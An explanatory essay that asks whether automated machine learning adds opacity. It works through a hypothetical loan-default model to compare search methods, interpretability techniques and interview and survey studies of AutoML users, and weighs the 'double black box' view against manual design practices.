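# Does automating machine learning make models harder to explain?

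## Automated pipelines and what there is to explain in them

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses and tunes the steps of a machine-learning pipeline in place of a person. The pipeline runs from raw data to a working model: cleaning the data, constructing features, choosing a model, tuning it and testing it. *Position* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024), which calls for a more human-centred AutoML, gives the field three aims: to speed up the building of models that predict well, to help researchers who develop new learning algorithms, and to open machine learning to experts in other fields who know little about it.

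People in that last group may have to defend the predictions of a pipeline they did not design and could not have designed. Researchers disagree about how much harder automation makes this. Some think it adds a search program to understand, when the model was already hard to understand. Others point out that people who design models by hand rarely explain their choices either, and that a search at least leaves a record. Judging between these views requires knowing what an AutoML system does and which of several different things an explanation should cover.

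### One loan model, built by hand and by search

An imaginary lender has a table of 40,000 past loans, one per row. The columns give the borrower's income, the amount and term of the loan, years in the current job, past missed payments and the date of the first credit account. A final column records whether the borrower defaulted. The lender wants to estimate the probability that each new applicant will default.

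An analyst who builds the model by hand first sets aside a fifth of the rows as a test set. The analyst then cleans the data. Some incomes are blank, and a value of −1 in the job column turns out to mean "unemployed", so the analyst fills in the blanks and gives unemployment its own column. Next, the analyst creates features. The analyst divides the monthly repayment by monthly income, guessing that the ratio will predict default better than either number alone, and converts the date of the first account into an age in years.

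The analyst tries two kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up a weighted score for each applicant and converts it to a probability. Gradient-boosted trees add up hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. The trees have hyperparameters, settings that someone must fix before training, such as the depth of each tree. The analyst trains a few versions with different settings on part of the remaining rows and compares them on the rest, the validation rows. Averaging the predictions of the best boosted trees and the logistic regression (an ensemble) lowers the error a little further. Finally, the analyst scores the finished pipeline once on the test set, which was held back until now.

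With AutoML, the analyst supplies the same table, names the column to predict, and sets a metric and a time limit. According to Databricks' *What is AutoML?*, the help page for one commercial tool, the software then cleans and prepares the data, trains and tunes models from several algorithms, picks the best model, and presents the results, with a notebook of source code for every trial.

Tools differ in how much of the pipeline they search. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts two well-known open-source libraries, *Auto-sklearn* and *AutoGluon*. Auto-sklearn searches over combinations of preprocessing steps and fairly simple models, then builds a greedy ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever trained model most improves the combined validation score. AutoGluon also relies on ensembles but leaves preprocessing out of the search, and it uses a wider range of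 models, including deep neural networks. The lender could easily end up with a weighted average of nine models, where the analyst would have stopped at two. Other combinations will probably have scored almost as well, but the software returns only one. The set of all models within a stated tolerance of the best is called the Rashomon set.

Lindauer and colleagues write that data scientists who predict credit risk at banks often use linear or other readable models, and sometimes forests or boosted trees. They add that being able to explain the model is often legally required, or at least highly desirable. They warn that unless the search itself includes this requirement, it may select a very complex model that is only marginally better than a simple one.

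### The problem in one formula

The reason for that warning is visible in the mathematics. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, formulated the task as one joint problem, which they named combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or CASH:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

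Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of available algorithms and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of hyperparameter settings that algorithm $A^{(j)}$ accepts. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the algorithm with settings $\lambda$ does on the validation rows after training on the training rows. In Auto-WEKA it is the share of validation rows the model misclassifies. The sum comes from k-fold cross-validation, in which the software cuts the data into $k$ equal parts, holds out each in turn for validation, trains on the others and averages the $k$ losses. *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (2020) states the same problem with a single split into training and validation rows, which takes less computing but gives a noisier estimate.

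Thornton and colleagues treat the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter. This choice is the root of a tree, with the other settings below it, because a setting such as decision-tree depth matters only if the search has picked a method that uses decision trees. Their search space, the set of candidates the search may try, includes 39 classifiers from the WEKA software package. Of these, 27 can be used alone, and the others wrap or combine them. The space also includes feature-selection methods, built from 3 ways of searching for useful columns and 8 ways of scoring them.

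The formula ranks candidates only by validation loss. A model that the lender's staff can read therefore has no advantage unless somebody restricts $\mathcal{A}$ to readable models or adds a complexity penalty to the loss.

### How a search arrives at its next candidate

No program can try all 39 classifiers with every combination of their settings. Search methods differ mainly in how they use earlier trials to choose the next one.

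Bayesian optimisation chooses the next configuration using a second, faster model, the surrogate. After each trial the program refits the surrogate to all the results, and the surrogate gives a predicted loss and a measure of uncertainty for any untried configuration. An acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a single score. Thornton and colleagues use expected improvement, the average of $\max\{c_{\min} - c(\lambda), 0\}$ under the surrogate's forecast, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest loss so far and $c(\lambda)$ is the candidate's unknown loss. Suppose the best loan pipeline so far gets 12% of validation rows wrong. The surrogate predicts 11.9% for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 12.5% for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.11 points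 for A and 0.57 for B, so the search tries B even though its predicted loss is higher. SMAC, one of the two optimisers in Auto-WEKA, uses a random forest as its surrogate. It also picks every second candidate at random, in case the surrogate is misleading, and can drop a weak candidate after a single fold.

Evolutionary search needs no forecast. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023), a survey of that field, describes the usual loop. The program trains a population of random candidates, picks parents with a preference for the accurate ones, changes them slightly to make children, trains the children and removes the worst or oldest members. A parent on the loan table might fill missing incomes with the median and then fit trees of depth six. Its child might use depth four instead, or add a step that rescales the columns. TPOT, an AutoML tool, applies this kind of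 search to whole pipelines. One successful variant of evolutionary search, regularized evolution, always drops the oldest candidate, even when it has the highest score.

Neural architecture search looks for the layers and connections of a neural network. The problem has the same form as the formula above, with a network design in place of the algorithm and its settings, but the search spaces are enormous. White and colleagues put one popular space, that of the method DARTS, at $10^{18}$ designs. Early systems used reinforcement learning to train a controller network that wrote out designs one component at a time, with the validation accuracy of each trained design as the reward. The best-known of these, from 2017, ran on 800 graphics processors for two weeks. Later "one-shot" methods train a single large network, the supernet, that contains every design in the space, and evaluate each candidate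 using the supernet's weights. DARTS does not evaluate candidates one by one. It attaches a number to every possible operation at every position, adjusts those numbers by gradient descent while the supernet trains, keeps the operation with the highest number at each position and retrains the resulting network from scratch. Shortcuts of this kind assume that designs rank the same with shared weights as they would after separate training. White and colleagues cite evidence for and against this assumption, and say it is hard to predict whether it holds in a particular case.

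A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code on its own, has no fixed list of options to search. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail. Every script the agent writes is stored with its score as a node in a tree. A hard-coded rule chooses the next step. The agent drafts a new solution if there are too few, debugs a broken script if that script has repair attempts left, and otherwise improves the best working one. The language model then writes the code from a prompt containing a short preview of the data and a summary of earlier attempts and their scores. When it improves a script, it must make exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in the score has one cause. The agent in *MLE-STAR* (2025) instead looks up suitable models with a web search, then uses ablation, which measures the effect of individual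 blocks of code, to decide which block to rewrite next.

The methods leave different material for explaining later why a search went where it did. One can recompute expected improvement from the stored trials, but AIDE gets the idea for its next change from a language model, and no comparable formula produces it.

### AutoML in use in 2026

All of these methods are still in use, though the mix has changed. *Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that before language models, systems such as Auto-WEKA, Auto-sklearn and H2O AutoML concentrated on pipeline search, tuning and model selection, while newer ones take instructions in plain language and have a language model generate or recommend the pipeline.

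Commercial products of the older kind have become less prominent but have not disappeared. Databricks stopped including AutoML as a built-in library in version 18.0 of its machine-learning runtime, but iyashk-DB (2026), a Databricks employee on the company's forum, says that customers still actively use it and install it separately. Google Cloud shut down its AutoML products for text and video in the summer of 2025 and directs users to its language model Gemini instead.

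For tables like the lender's, there is a newer rival to search of any kind. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its makers have trained in advance on synthetic tables. It takes the whole loan table as input, together with the new applicants, and gives predictions in one pass, with no training on the lender's data. In Fu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM-Auto*, one such model, TabFM, rates 1785 on a benchmark of 51 datasets, against 1668 for the strongest AutoGluon setting. (The scale is Elo, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1000.)

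Fu and colleagues then had a coding agent edit four pieces of Python code around TabFM, which stays frozen. The code cleans the table, constructs features, chooses which rows the model receives and corrects its output. The agent gets at most 96 trials or six hours on one graphics processor per dataset. The best version reaches a score of 2013. On a dataset about employees' access rights, the agent deleted a duplicate column and wrote 53 new ones, all of them counts, such as the number of distinct resources under each manager. Anyone who knows Python can read that code, but it doesn't explain how the network, which has 400 million parameters, turns the columns into predictions.

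Architecture search has changed in a similar way. A person normally drew up the search space, but in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) a language model does it. The model designs a first network and divides it into as many as 20 slots with up to eight alternatives each, and conventional evolutionary search then explores the combinations. The method beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. Some of those baselines were networks that experts had designed for the task.

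### What one may ask about a refused loan

Suppose the lender's AutoML pipeline gives an applicant a 21% chance of default and the lender refuses the loan. Someone who asks for an explanation could want any of several things. Lindauer and colleagues sort these into four levels of interpretability, three from earlier work and one of their own.

| Question | Level in Lindauer and colleagues |
|---|---|
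| Why did this applicant get 21%? | Model |
| How do income, loan size and the rest affect predictions in general? | Model |
| Did training converge, and what do the learning curves look like? | Learning algorithm |
| Why this pipeline, and how did the hyperparameters affect the result? | AutoML system |
| Which design choices make one AutoML system do better than another across many datasets? | Comparative performance of AutoML |

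An explanation at one level does not answer questions at another. The lender may be able to explain fully why boosted trees beat logistic regression on its data without giving the applicant a reason for the refusal. Likewise, knowing how the model treats income does not show whether the search tested a simpler model fairly.

What needs explaining also depends on who is asking. According to Lindauer and colleagues, experts in the subject matter, such as loan officers, mostly care about the final model. Machine-learning practitioners also want to know why the system returned that model rather than another. Researchers often care more about the effect of the hyperparameters than about any particular model. If an analyst had built everything by hand and kept no notes, only the top two rows of the table would look the same, and the question about the pipeline would become a question about the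 analyst.

### Models one can read, and explanations added afterwards

There are two ways to explain the model itself. One is to use an interpretable model, whose structure a person can read and follow, such as a small decision tree or an additive model. An additive model sums one curve per feature, so the lender can plot the curve for income and see what each level of income adds to the predicted risk. Because the curve is part of the model, the plot shows exactly what the model computes from income. But an automated search can still replace income and loan size with an obscure combination of the two, and a curve for that combination, though exact, is of little use to a loan officer.

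The other way is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model that a separate method produces. Many such methods are model-agnostic, which Christoph Molnar's dissertation on the subject describes as working the same way whether the model is a neural network or a decision tree. They suit AutoML, where nobody knows in advance what kind of model will be selected, and they may be the only practical choice for the lender's average of nine models. But a post-hoc explanation can be wrong, so somebody has to check that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computes.

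Three of these methods come up again and again. Permutation importance scores a feature by the damage done when its values no longer carry information. To score income, one takes the test rows, shuffles the income column so that each applicant gets someone else's income, runs the model again and notes how much the error rises. In lecture slides on the method, SLDS-LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, the formula averages this over $m$ shuffles:

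$$\widehat{PFI}_S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\left[R_{\text{emp}}\big(\hat f, \tilde D_S^{(r)}\big) - R_{\text{emp}}\big(\hat f, D\big)\right]$$

$\hat f$ is the trained model, $D$ the test data, $\tilde D_S^{(r)}$ the same data after the $r$-th shuffle of feature $S$, and $R_{\text{emp}}$ the average loss. The result depends on the choice of loss. *Permutation feature importance*, a manual page for the scikit-learn software library, gives an example on diabetes data where different metrics rank the features in about the same order. It warns that the rankings can differ, particularly when one class is rare, as loan defaults usually are. If 5% of borrowers default, a model may estimate nearly everyone's risk at below 50% and so label nearly everyone a good borrower. Shuffling income then barely changes the share of correct labels, and income looks unimportant. The same shuffle could sharply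 lower a metric that measures how well the model ranks applicants by risk.

Partial dependence shows the direction and shape of an effect, which an importance score leaves out. Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* defines it as

$$\hat f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\left[\hat f(x_S, X_C)\right] = \int \hat f(x_S, X_C)\, d\mathbb{P}(X_C)$$

where $x_S$ is the feature of interest and $X_C$ stands for all the others. In practice one replaces the expectation with an average over the $n$ rows of the data:

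$$\hat f_S(x_S) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\big(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\big)$$

For the lender, this means setting every borrower's income to 20,000, leaving the other columns alone, and averaging the model's predictions. Repeating this at 30,000, 40,000 and so on gives the points of a curve. The method assumes that the feature is uncorrelated with the others. An older edition of *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* notes that when this assumption fails, the average includes data points that are very unlikely or even impossible. Loan size tends to rise with income, so the average at 20,000 includes predictions for borrowers with loans that no bank would have granted at that income, and the model was trained on no one like them.

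Shapley-based scores explain a single applicant's prediction by dividing the gap between it and the average prediction among the features. If the average predicted risk is 8% and the refused applicant's is 21%, the gap is 13 percentage points. Past missed payments might account for 9 of these, the size of the loan for 6, and a long spell in the same job for minus 2. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to the ones already known, over every order in which the features could be added. The shares always add up to the gap, which makes them attractive to anyone who has to write a refusal letter.

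Such scores usually come from separate software, which the lender may have to find itself. Google Cloud deprecated its explanation service, Vertex Explainable AI, on 16 March 2026 and will switch it off a year later. It suggests two open-source libraries as alternatives: SHAP, which computes Shapley-based scores, and LIME, which fits a simple model that approximates the complex one around a single prediction.

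## The view that automation adds a second layer of opacity

The lender can use SHAP or LIME to estimate how much each feature raised an applicant's predicted risk, but neither tool shows why the search returned that model. Some people who work with AutoML regard the search as a second black box around the first.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 people who had used AutoML at work. Two of them called it a "double black-box", reasoning that machine learning is already a black box and automating it adds another layer. One was a research manager at a technology company with 16 years' experience of machine learning, the other a university researcher with three. Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2022), in *XAutoML*, write of "a black-box that creates another black-box" and complain that users can only take the result or leave it. According to Coors, Schalk and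 colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Componentwise Boosting*, the usual output of AutoML "adds another layer of opacity for users".

The phrases are nearly the same, but they describe different problems. Sun's interviewees and Zöller and colleagues mean that users cannot see how the search arrived at its model. Coors and colleagues mean that AutoML tends to return large ensembles, which are harder to interpret than one simple model. The lender could have either problem without the other. It might have a complete public record of the search but still get an unreadable average of nine models, or it might get a decision tree with four leaves from a search it cannot inspect.

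### What AutoML users told interviewers

Sun and colleagues interviewed participants by video between May and July 2022, for 45 minutes on average. They recruited just over half of them by word of mouth and the rest through company mailing lists and social media. The participants worked in fields from healthcare to music streaming and had 2 to 16 years of experience with machine learning. A sample like this can show what kinds of complaint exist, but not how common they are.

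Lack of transparency was one of three main complaints, along with lack of customisation and worries about privacy. Some participants could not properly judge the outcome. A data scientist in healthcare, for example, recalled a platform that reported only precision for classification. On the loan table, precision is the share of applicants flagged as future defaulters who do default, so a lender given only precision would not know how many defaulters the model had missed. Other participants could not follow the process. Sun and colleagues write that most platforms explain which features matter to the suggested model but are vague about how the search found it.

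The participants found ways around both problems. To check outcomes, some calculated extra metrics themselves. An engineer at an insurance company ran credit scores through the firm's older, trusted model and then through AutoML, and became suspicious if the two differed much. This catches gross errors, but it also casts suspicion on a new model that corrects the old one's mistakes. To check the process, one engineer looked at whether the learning curves made sense, and a researcher sampled several searches and compared what they had found. Six participants drew their own charts, often because they had to explain the results to clients. One of the six worked at a company whose in-house tool displayed its search as it ran, and for this person AutoML was "no longer a black box".

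Xin, Wu and colleagues had earlier interviewed 16 users for *Whither AutoML?* (2021). The users also rated their tools on eight qualities, and transparency was the lowest-rated quality of cloud tools. One data scientist had a model from a commercial tool with a reported accuracy of about 94%, but could not get close to that figure in tests. The data scientist spent a couple of hours trying to see the model's structure and eventually gave up on AutoML. Six of the 16 users said they went back to building models by hand for critical projects.

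Results from larger samples are more mixed. Calefato, Quaranta and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering*, surveyed 45 engineers and researchers with AutoML experience. About half (51%) rated the transparency of the process as low or very low, yet 73% had high or very high confidence in the results. The survey doesn't show whether many of them trusted results they should have doubted or had tested the models well enough not to need an explanation of the search.

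*A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 academic sources and 108 others, such as blog posts and analysts' reports, on the AutoML tools used in industry. Of the 25 limitations it lists, lack of transparency tied for the most frequently reported with the complaint that AutoML does not replace data scientists. Only 16 of the 162 sources reported lack of transparency, including the study by Xin and colleagues, while 27 praised AutoML for opening machine learning to people with little training in it.

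### The argument in five steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument, but their complaints fit together into one:

1. Understanding a model includes knowing why someone designed it as they did.
2. A search replaces such reasons with a validation score.
3. A search that rewards only accuracy drifts towards ensembles and other complex models.
4. Vendors withhold the details of the search.
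5. The people who use AutoML are often those least able to check it.

If the first two claims are true, automation hides something about every model it produces, even a very simple one. The other three claims describe circumstances that make the problem worse, and each might not apply to a particular tool or user.

### Whether design reasons are part of understanding a model

Practitioners often behave as if they are. In Xin and colleagues' study, those who returned to manual work wanted to be able to justify the architecture and hyperparameters as well as the predictions. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, interviewed 20 practitioners and surveyed 71 to find out why so many avoid the most efficient tuning methods. One of the six goals they identified was to understand the model better. An analyst who tries trees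 of depth two, four and eight on the loan table and sees no gain after four learns that complicated interactions between features probably matter little for default, which someone who receives only the winning setting does not learn.

Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for justifying the result. Opacity in this sense is always relative to a person. Under this definition, the disagreement is over whether the reasons for a design are among the relevant elements.

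Automation does not seem to make the refused applicant's prediction harder to explain. Suppose the analyst and the automated search independently arrive at the same 300 trees. Both models calculate the applicant's 21% chance of default with the same arithmetic, so any explanation of one prediction is equally good for the other. *Integration Of Evolutionary Automated Machine Learning With Structural Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) also separates a model's reasoning from the choice of pipeline, and notes that obscure decision criteria are not unique to AutoML.

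The lender's risk department, by contrast, has to decide whether the model will still work next year, when interest rates have changed. It would help to know that the analyst chose the ratio of repayment to income because it should keep its meaning in a recession, and not because it happened to perform best on old data. So the claim holds for people who must vouch for a model, but it is weak for people who want to know how the model affected them.

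Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also distinguishes between knowing a program's algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened on a particular run. This distinction fits AutoML well. Anyone can learn the first two about an open-source AutoML library by reading its papers and code. But only a log of the run would show why the lender got these nine models and not nine others, because the result depends on the random seed, the time limit and which trials crashed.

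### A score in place of reasons

A validation score is a poor substitute for a reason when a column leaks information about the outcome. For example, the loan table might have a column for the date on which the lender assigned a debt collector. Staff fill it in only after a borrower stops paying, so it predicts default almost perfectly but is useless for new applicants. An analyst who knows what the column means will delete it, but an automated search will keep it because it improves the score on validation rows that contain the same column. A data scientist at a travel company told Xin and colleagues that their tool detected such leaks only when a column's correlation with the outcome was around 99.99%.

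The score also explains little when many candidates nearly tie. Zöller and colleagues write that AutoML systems tend to produce extremely diverse pipelines with no significant differences in performance. If the winner misclassifies 12.0% of the validation rows and a quite different pipeline misclassifies 12.1%, a new split of the data could easily reverse the order. The winner's better score then hardly explains why the lender should use it rather than the other pipeline.

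Defenders of AutoML can answer that a score is at least a reason other people can check. Hasebrook and colleagues describe manual tuning as dependent on experience, tacit knowledge and intuition, and therefore "not replicable at all". A biomedical researcher in Xin and colleagues' study had seen AutoML beat the conventional choices with models the researcher would never have tried, and called it the "no assumptions approach".

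This view overstates the case, because people still make assumptions before the search starts. None of the 45 respondents to Calefato and colleagues' survey ran AutoML fully automatically. About half (22) selected methods and parameters in advance. Another 12 approved the system's proposals before it carried them out, and 9 let it run but could step in. The research manager who spoke of a double black box described asking industry experts how much stock a firm should hold and then writing their advice into the objective.

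After an automated search, the lender can still explain why it chose its metric, deleted the debt-collector column and allowed boosted trees. It loses the reasons for choices made within the search space, such as a tree depth of six rather than five, though an analyst might not have had a good reason for that either.

### The pull towards complex models

Coors and colleagues observe that systems such as Auto-sklearn, H2O AutoML and TPOT are built for high accuracy and so generate ensembles "that consist almost exclusively of blackbox models". A search that ranks candidates only by validation loss tends to favor ensembles, because averaging models often lowers the loss slightly.

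But automated search favors complicated models because of its objective and its list of permitted models, and a person can change both. An automated tool once gave a biomedical researcher in Xin and colleagues' study a very complicated pipeline for a regression problem. The researcher then limited the search to the elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and got a better result.

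Coors and colleagues suspect that such cases are common. Their own system, autocompboost, first fits one curve per feature, then adds interactions between pairs of features, and uses deep trees only for what remains. On the well-known Adult dataset, the curves accounted for 53.6% of the total reduction in error, the pairs for 28.6% and the deep trees for 17.9%, so more than four fifths of the improvement came from parts that a person can plot. This is one illustrative dataset, though, and the remaining 17.9% could matter a good deal to a lender.

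Automated searches don't always select complex models, either. Calefato and colleagues used AutoML tools to classify two collections of software developers' comments by sentiment. One tool, AutoGoal, selected a perceptron for the first collection and a linear support vector machine for the second, both simple linear classifiers. On the first collection, the perceptron labelled 81% of the comments correctly, while the best tool, DataRobot, reached 92% with a convolutional neural network. An analyst who cared only about accuracy would also have preferred the neural network.

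### What vendors withhold

A software engineer told Sun and colleagues that cloud services do not let users download the models they build because the models are "corporate properties". Vendors also hide the search, and Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons: vendors regard their methods as intellectual property, and they may think ordinary users could not understand the details.

Quaranta and colleagues cite a test by Schwen and colleagues in which AutoML Vision, Google's tool for images, provided no logs or reports on how it initialised the network, searched for an architecture or tuned the hyperparameters. When Calefato and colleagues listed the algorithm behind each tool's result, they could only put a question mark beside Google Vertex AI. An earlier version of the review, *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (2024), adds the risk that a tool's internals change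 without users noticing. The lender might rerun the tool on an identical table a year later, get a different pipeline, and be unable to find out whether chance or a software update was responsible.

Other vendors disclose much more. Xin and colleagues report that Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot lets users export its code and intermediate results to notebooks, and that both Amazon and Microsoft summarise the models they tried. Databricks supplies a notebook for every trial. The published evidence is also getting old. Quaranta and colleagues included nothing from after 2022, and vendors have since changed or withdrawn some of the products.

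Calefato and colleagues also found that seven of the eight commercial tools they examined had features for explaining models, while none of the four open-source tools did. Commercial tools were therefore not more opaque in every respect. Their explanation features mostly provide post-hoc explanations of predictions and do not show how the tool searched for a model. A lender that bought a commercial tool in 2023 might have found it easier to explain why it refused a loan, while one using an open-source library could inspect the search but needed separate software to explain predictions.

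### Users who cannot check

For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 people who did or managed data work in organisations of many sizes. Participants believed that AutoML was widening a gap in data knowledge that complicates the division of work between, for example, data scientists and business analysts. The study did not measure this gap, and only eight participants were actively using AutoML. The others were experimenting with it or only knew about it.

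Other studies describe how users might experience such a gap. A product manager who used AutoML to detect fraud told Xin et al. that explaining a decision to business colleagues would mean going back to the documentation of 300 algorithms. Zöller et al. consider it "practically impossible" for experts in fields other than machine learning to validate the many candidates and choose among them. In interviews by Sun et al., the less experienced users relied on the features the platform offered and were less likely to devise their own checks.

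Yet the people in these studies are mostly not beginners. Xin and colleagues class only two of their 16 participants as novices, and 35 of Calefato and colleagues' 45 respondents had at least three years' experience of machine learning. This may reflect how participants were recruited more than who uses AutoML. Calefato and colleagues sought engineers, and a loan officer who builds one model with a web tool is unlikely to answer a survey about machine-learning workflows.

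The research manager who called AutoML a double black box had more experience than anyone else in Sun and colleagues' sample, so the complaint probably did not come from a lack of training.

Whether AutoML adds opacity for a novice also depends on what the novice would do without it. One novice in Xin and colleagues' study, a supply-chain programme manager, valued AutoML because it avoided "a massive engagement with multiple consultants". The manager might have been no better able to check a model built by consultants, but the consultants could have answered questions about it.

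### Secrecy, skill and mathematics

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. An organisation may keep a system secret, the person looking at it may lack the technical skill to read it, or the mathematics may be on a scale that no one can follow, however skilled and well informed. Automation contributes to each in a different way.

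| Source of opacity | At the lender | What automation itself adds |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The vendor will not release the list of trials. | Nothing. The vendor could publish it, and a consultancy can be just as secretive about a model built by hand. |
| Lack of skill | The loan officer has the notebook but cannot read code. | An indirect effect. People with less training can build models, and they get less practice in the process. |
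| Mathematics | Nobody can follow the 21% through nine models, or say in plain terms why one trial led to the next. | The calculations of the search, and often a more complex model. |

Xin and colleagues use Burrell's idea of opacity through lack of skill to argue that people come to understand models by building them, so a tool that does the building also takes away the chance to learn. If they are right, automation could make even trained users less able to understand their own models. However, some of their participants learned new modelling techniques by studying what the search had tried.

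One of their interviews comes close to isolating the mathematics as the source of opacity, because neither secrecy nor a lack of training was the problem. A machine-learning researcher was using an open-source tool to detect brand logos in images. The researcher could log every run and inspect every architecture, and gave the tool five out of five for visibility, but said of the resulting networks, "I got no idea what it's doing", and described connections all over the place and unconventional layers.

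The same researcher also complained of lacking the hands-on experience needed to sign off on such a model. The discomfort may therefore have come from the strangeness of the networks, or from being unable to feel responsible for networks the researcher had not built. One interview is not enough to tell which, and a colleague's eccentric hand-made design might have caused the same discomfort.

How much opacity the search itself adds depends on the method. A data scientist quoted by Xin and colleagues objected that AutoML "is also an ML model" and that nobody says how it was trained. This is a fair description of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a surrogate model, but not of grid search, which is easy to understand because it tries a fixed list of settings and keeps the best. Evolutionary search lies in between because its rules are short but each change is partly random. A coding agent adds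 the most opacity, since the language model behind it is at least as hard to explain as any model it is likely to build for the lender.

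## The view that automated design is no more opaque than design by hand

Defenders of automation doubt that replacing a human designer with a search adds a second black box, because the designer's choices can be hard to explain too. The lender's analyst chose a tree depth after trying a few values, kept no list of the ones that did worse, and would probably have to reconstruct the reason if the risk department asked a year later. Before an AutoML run on the same table can start, somebody has to specify what it may try and which score it should optimise, and the run can save every trial.

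### How people design networks

In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) give the least flattering account of manual design, which they call "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual way of training a network. In their account, graduate students take an existing network, measure its performance and modify it by trial and error. If a change helps a little, they continue in that direction until they have a publishable result, at which point "an explanation is forged". HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, means presenting an idea that came from the results as if it had come before them. Gencoglu and colleagues are describing their own field, and they don't count how many papers follow the pattern.

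In *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, Philipp (2021) names history, computing efficiency, and trial and error as the three main influences on network design. Designers once gave each unit an S-shaped response, the sigmoid, because it seemed the closest smooth approximation to a brain cell that either fires or does not. They favour operations such as matrix multiplication partly because graphics processors run them quickly. Only a handful of the thousands of design ideas from the preceding decade spread widely, and Philipp writes that nobody has fully explained why even those work.

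Some of these reasons are sound, but a designer may be able to justify a network without being able to say why it suits the task. A risk department, for example, can learn nothing about next year's defaults from how fast a network runs on a graphics processor.

### What researchers write down about tuning

Many researchers still tune hyperparameters by hand. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) surveyed 99 studies that used deep learning to predict how well software performs under different settings. Researchers tuned manually in 63 of them, used grid search in 27, and used a more sophisticated method in only three.

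Researchers often don't report most of what they tried. *Show Your Work* (2019) checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave the best hyperparameter values, but only 14% named the search strategy, 10% the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched. Readers could usually copy the best settings but could not tell which alternatives had been tried.

Documentation is worst for the baselines, the older methods that a new model has to beat. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 73% of articles discussed tuning the new model, though only 14 articles gave the ranges and four gave the best values. For the baselines, 78% gave no information about tuning. A simple baseline that is badly tuned can make a complex model look necessary. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi,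 Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on classifying Amazon electronics reviews as positive or negative. Carefully tuned logistic regression classified 91.56% correctly, compared with 91.58% for one convolutional neural network and 92.22% for another. A researcher who had left the logistic regression at its default settings might have concluded that the task needed a neural network.

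These audits cover academic papers, and a lender's internal records could be better or worse. The audits also do not compare hand design with automation. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) audited 87 papers, of which 20 never mentioned tuning and another nine described manual tuning with no procedure that others could repeat. But some of those 20 may have used a software toolkit that tuned the model automatically, in which case the automated tuning left no published record either.

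### What a search puts on record

Franceschi and colleagues argue that automated tuning will make research easier to reproduce, provided that researchers publish the tuning algorithm, the computing resources available to it and the search space. *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022), another version of the study by Hasebrook and colleagues, explains that anyone who knows the search space, the random-number generator and its seed can repeat a random search. After manual tuning, by contrast, usually only the hyperparameter values are known, "while reasons for the selection of these values remain unclear".

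Automation does force someone to write down the search space and the objective, but that person may be a software developer the lender has never met. A lender that accepts the defaults has not thought about which models to allow and may not know what the defaults are. Coding agents weaken the argument further, because nobody has to list the agents' options in advance.

Repeating a run can also be difficult in practice. If a search has a six-hour limit, a faster computer completes more trials and may select a different model. Few people have the hardware to rerun one of the large early architecture searches. Gencoglu and colleagues criticize automation as well as graduate students. They cite work showing that published architecture searches often lacked code and that random search did about as well as some elaborate methods. They also think AutoML encourages HARKing too, because the methods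 are so complicated, and researchers so seldom remove components one at a time, that it is hard to tell what made a design succeed.

The slogan "AutoML should automate, not obfuscate" comes from *Putting the Human Back in the AutoML Loop* (2020), a comparison of seven commercial services by Tsamardinos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues. (The maker of JADBio, one of the seven, hosts the paper on its website.) Xanthopoulos's thesis, *A Qualitative, Quantitative and User-based Methodology of Automated Machine Learning Systems Evaluation*, also uses the slogan and adds that users should be able to examine and verify the analysis. In December 2019, three of the services displayed the steps of the analysis as a graph, one of them only for certain models. Three others listed the pipelines they had tried, and the seventh, Darwin, showed nothing.

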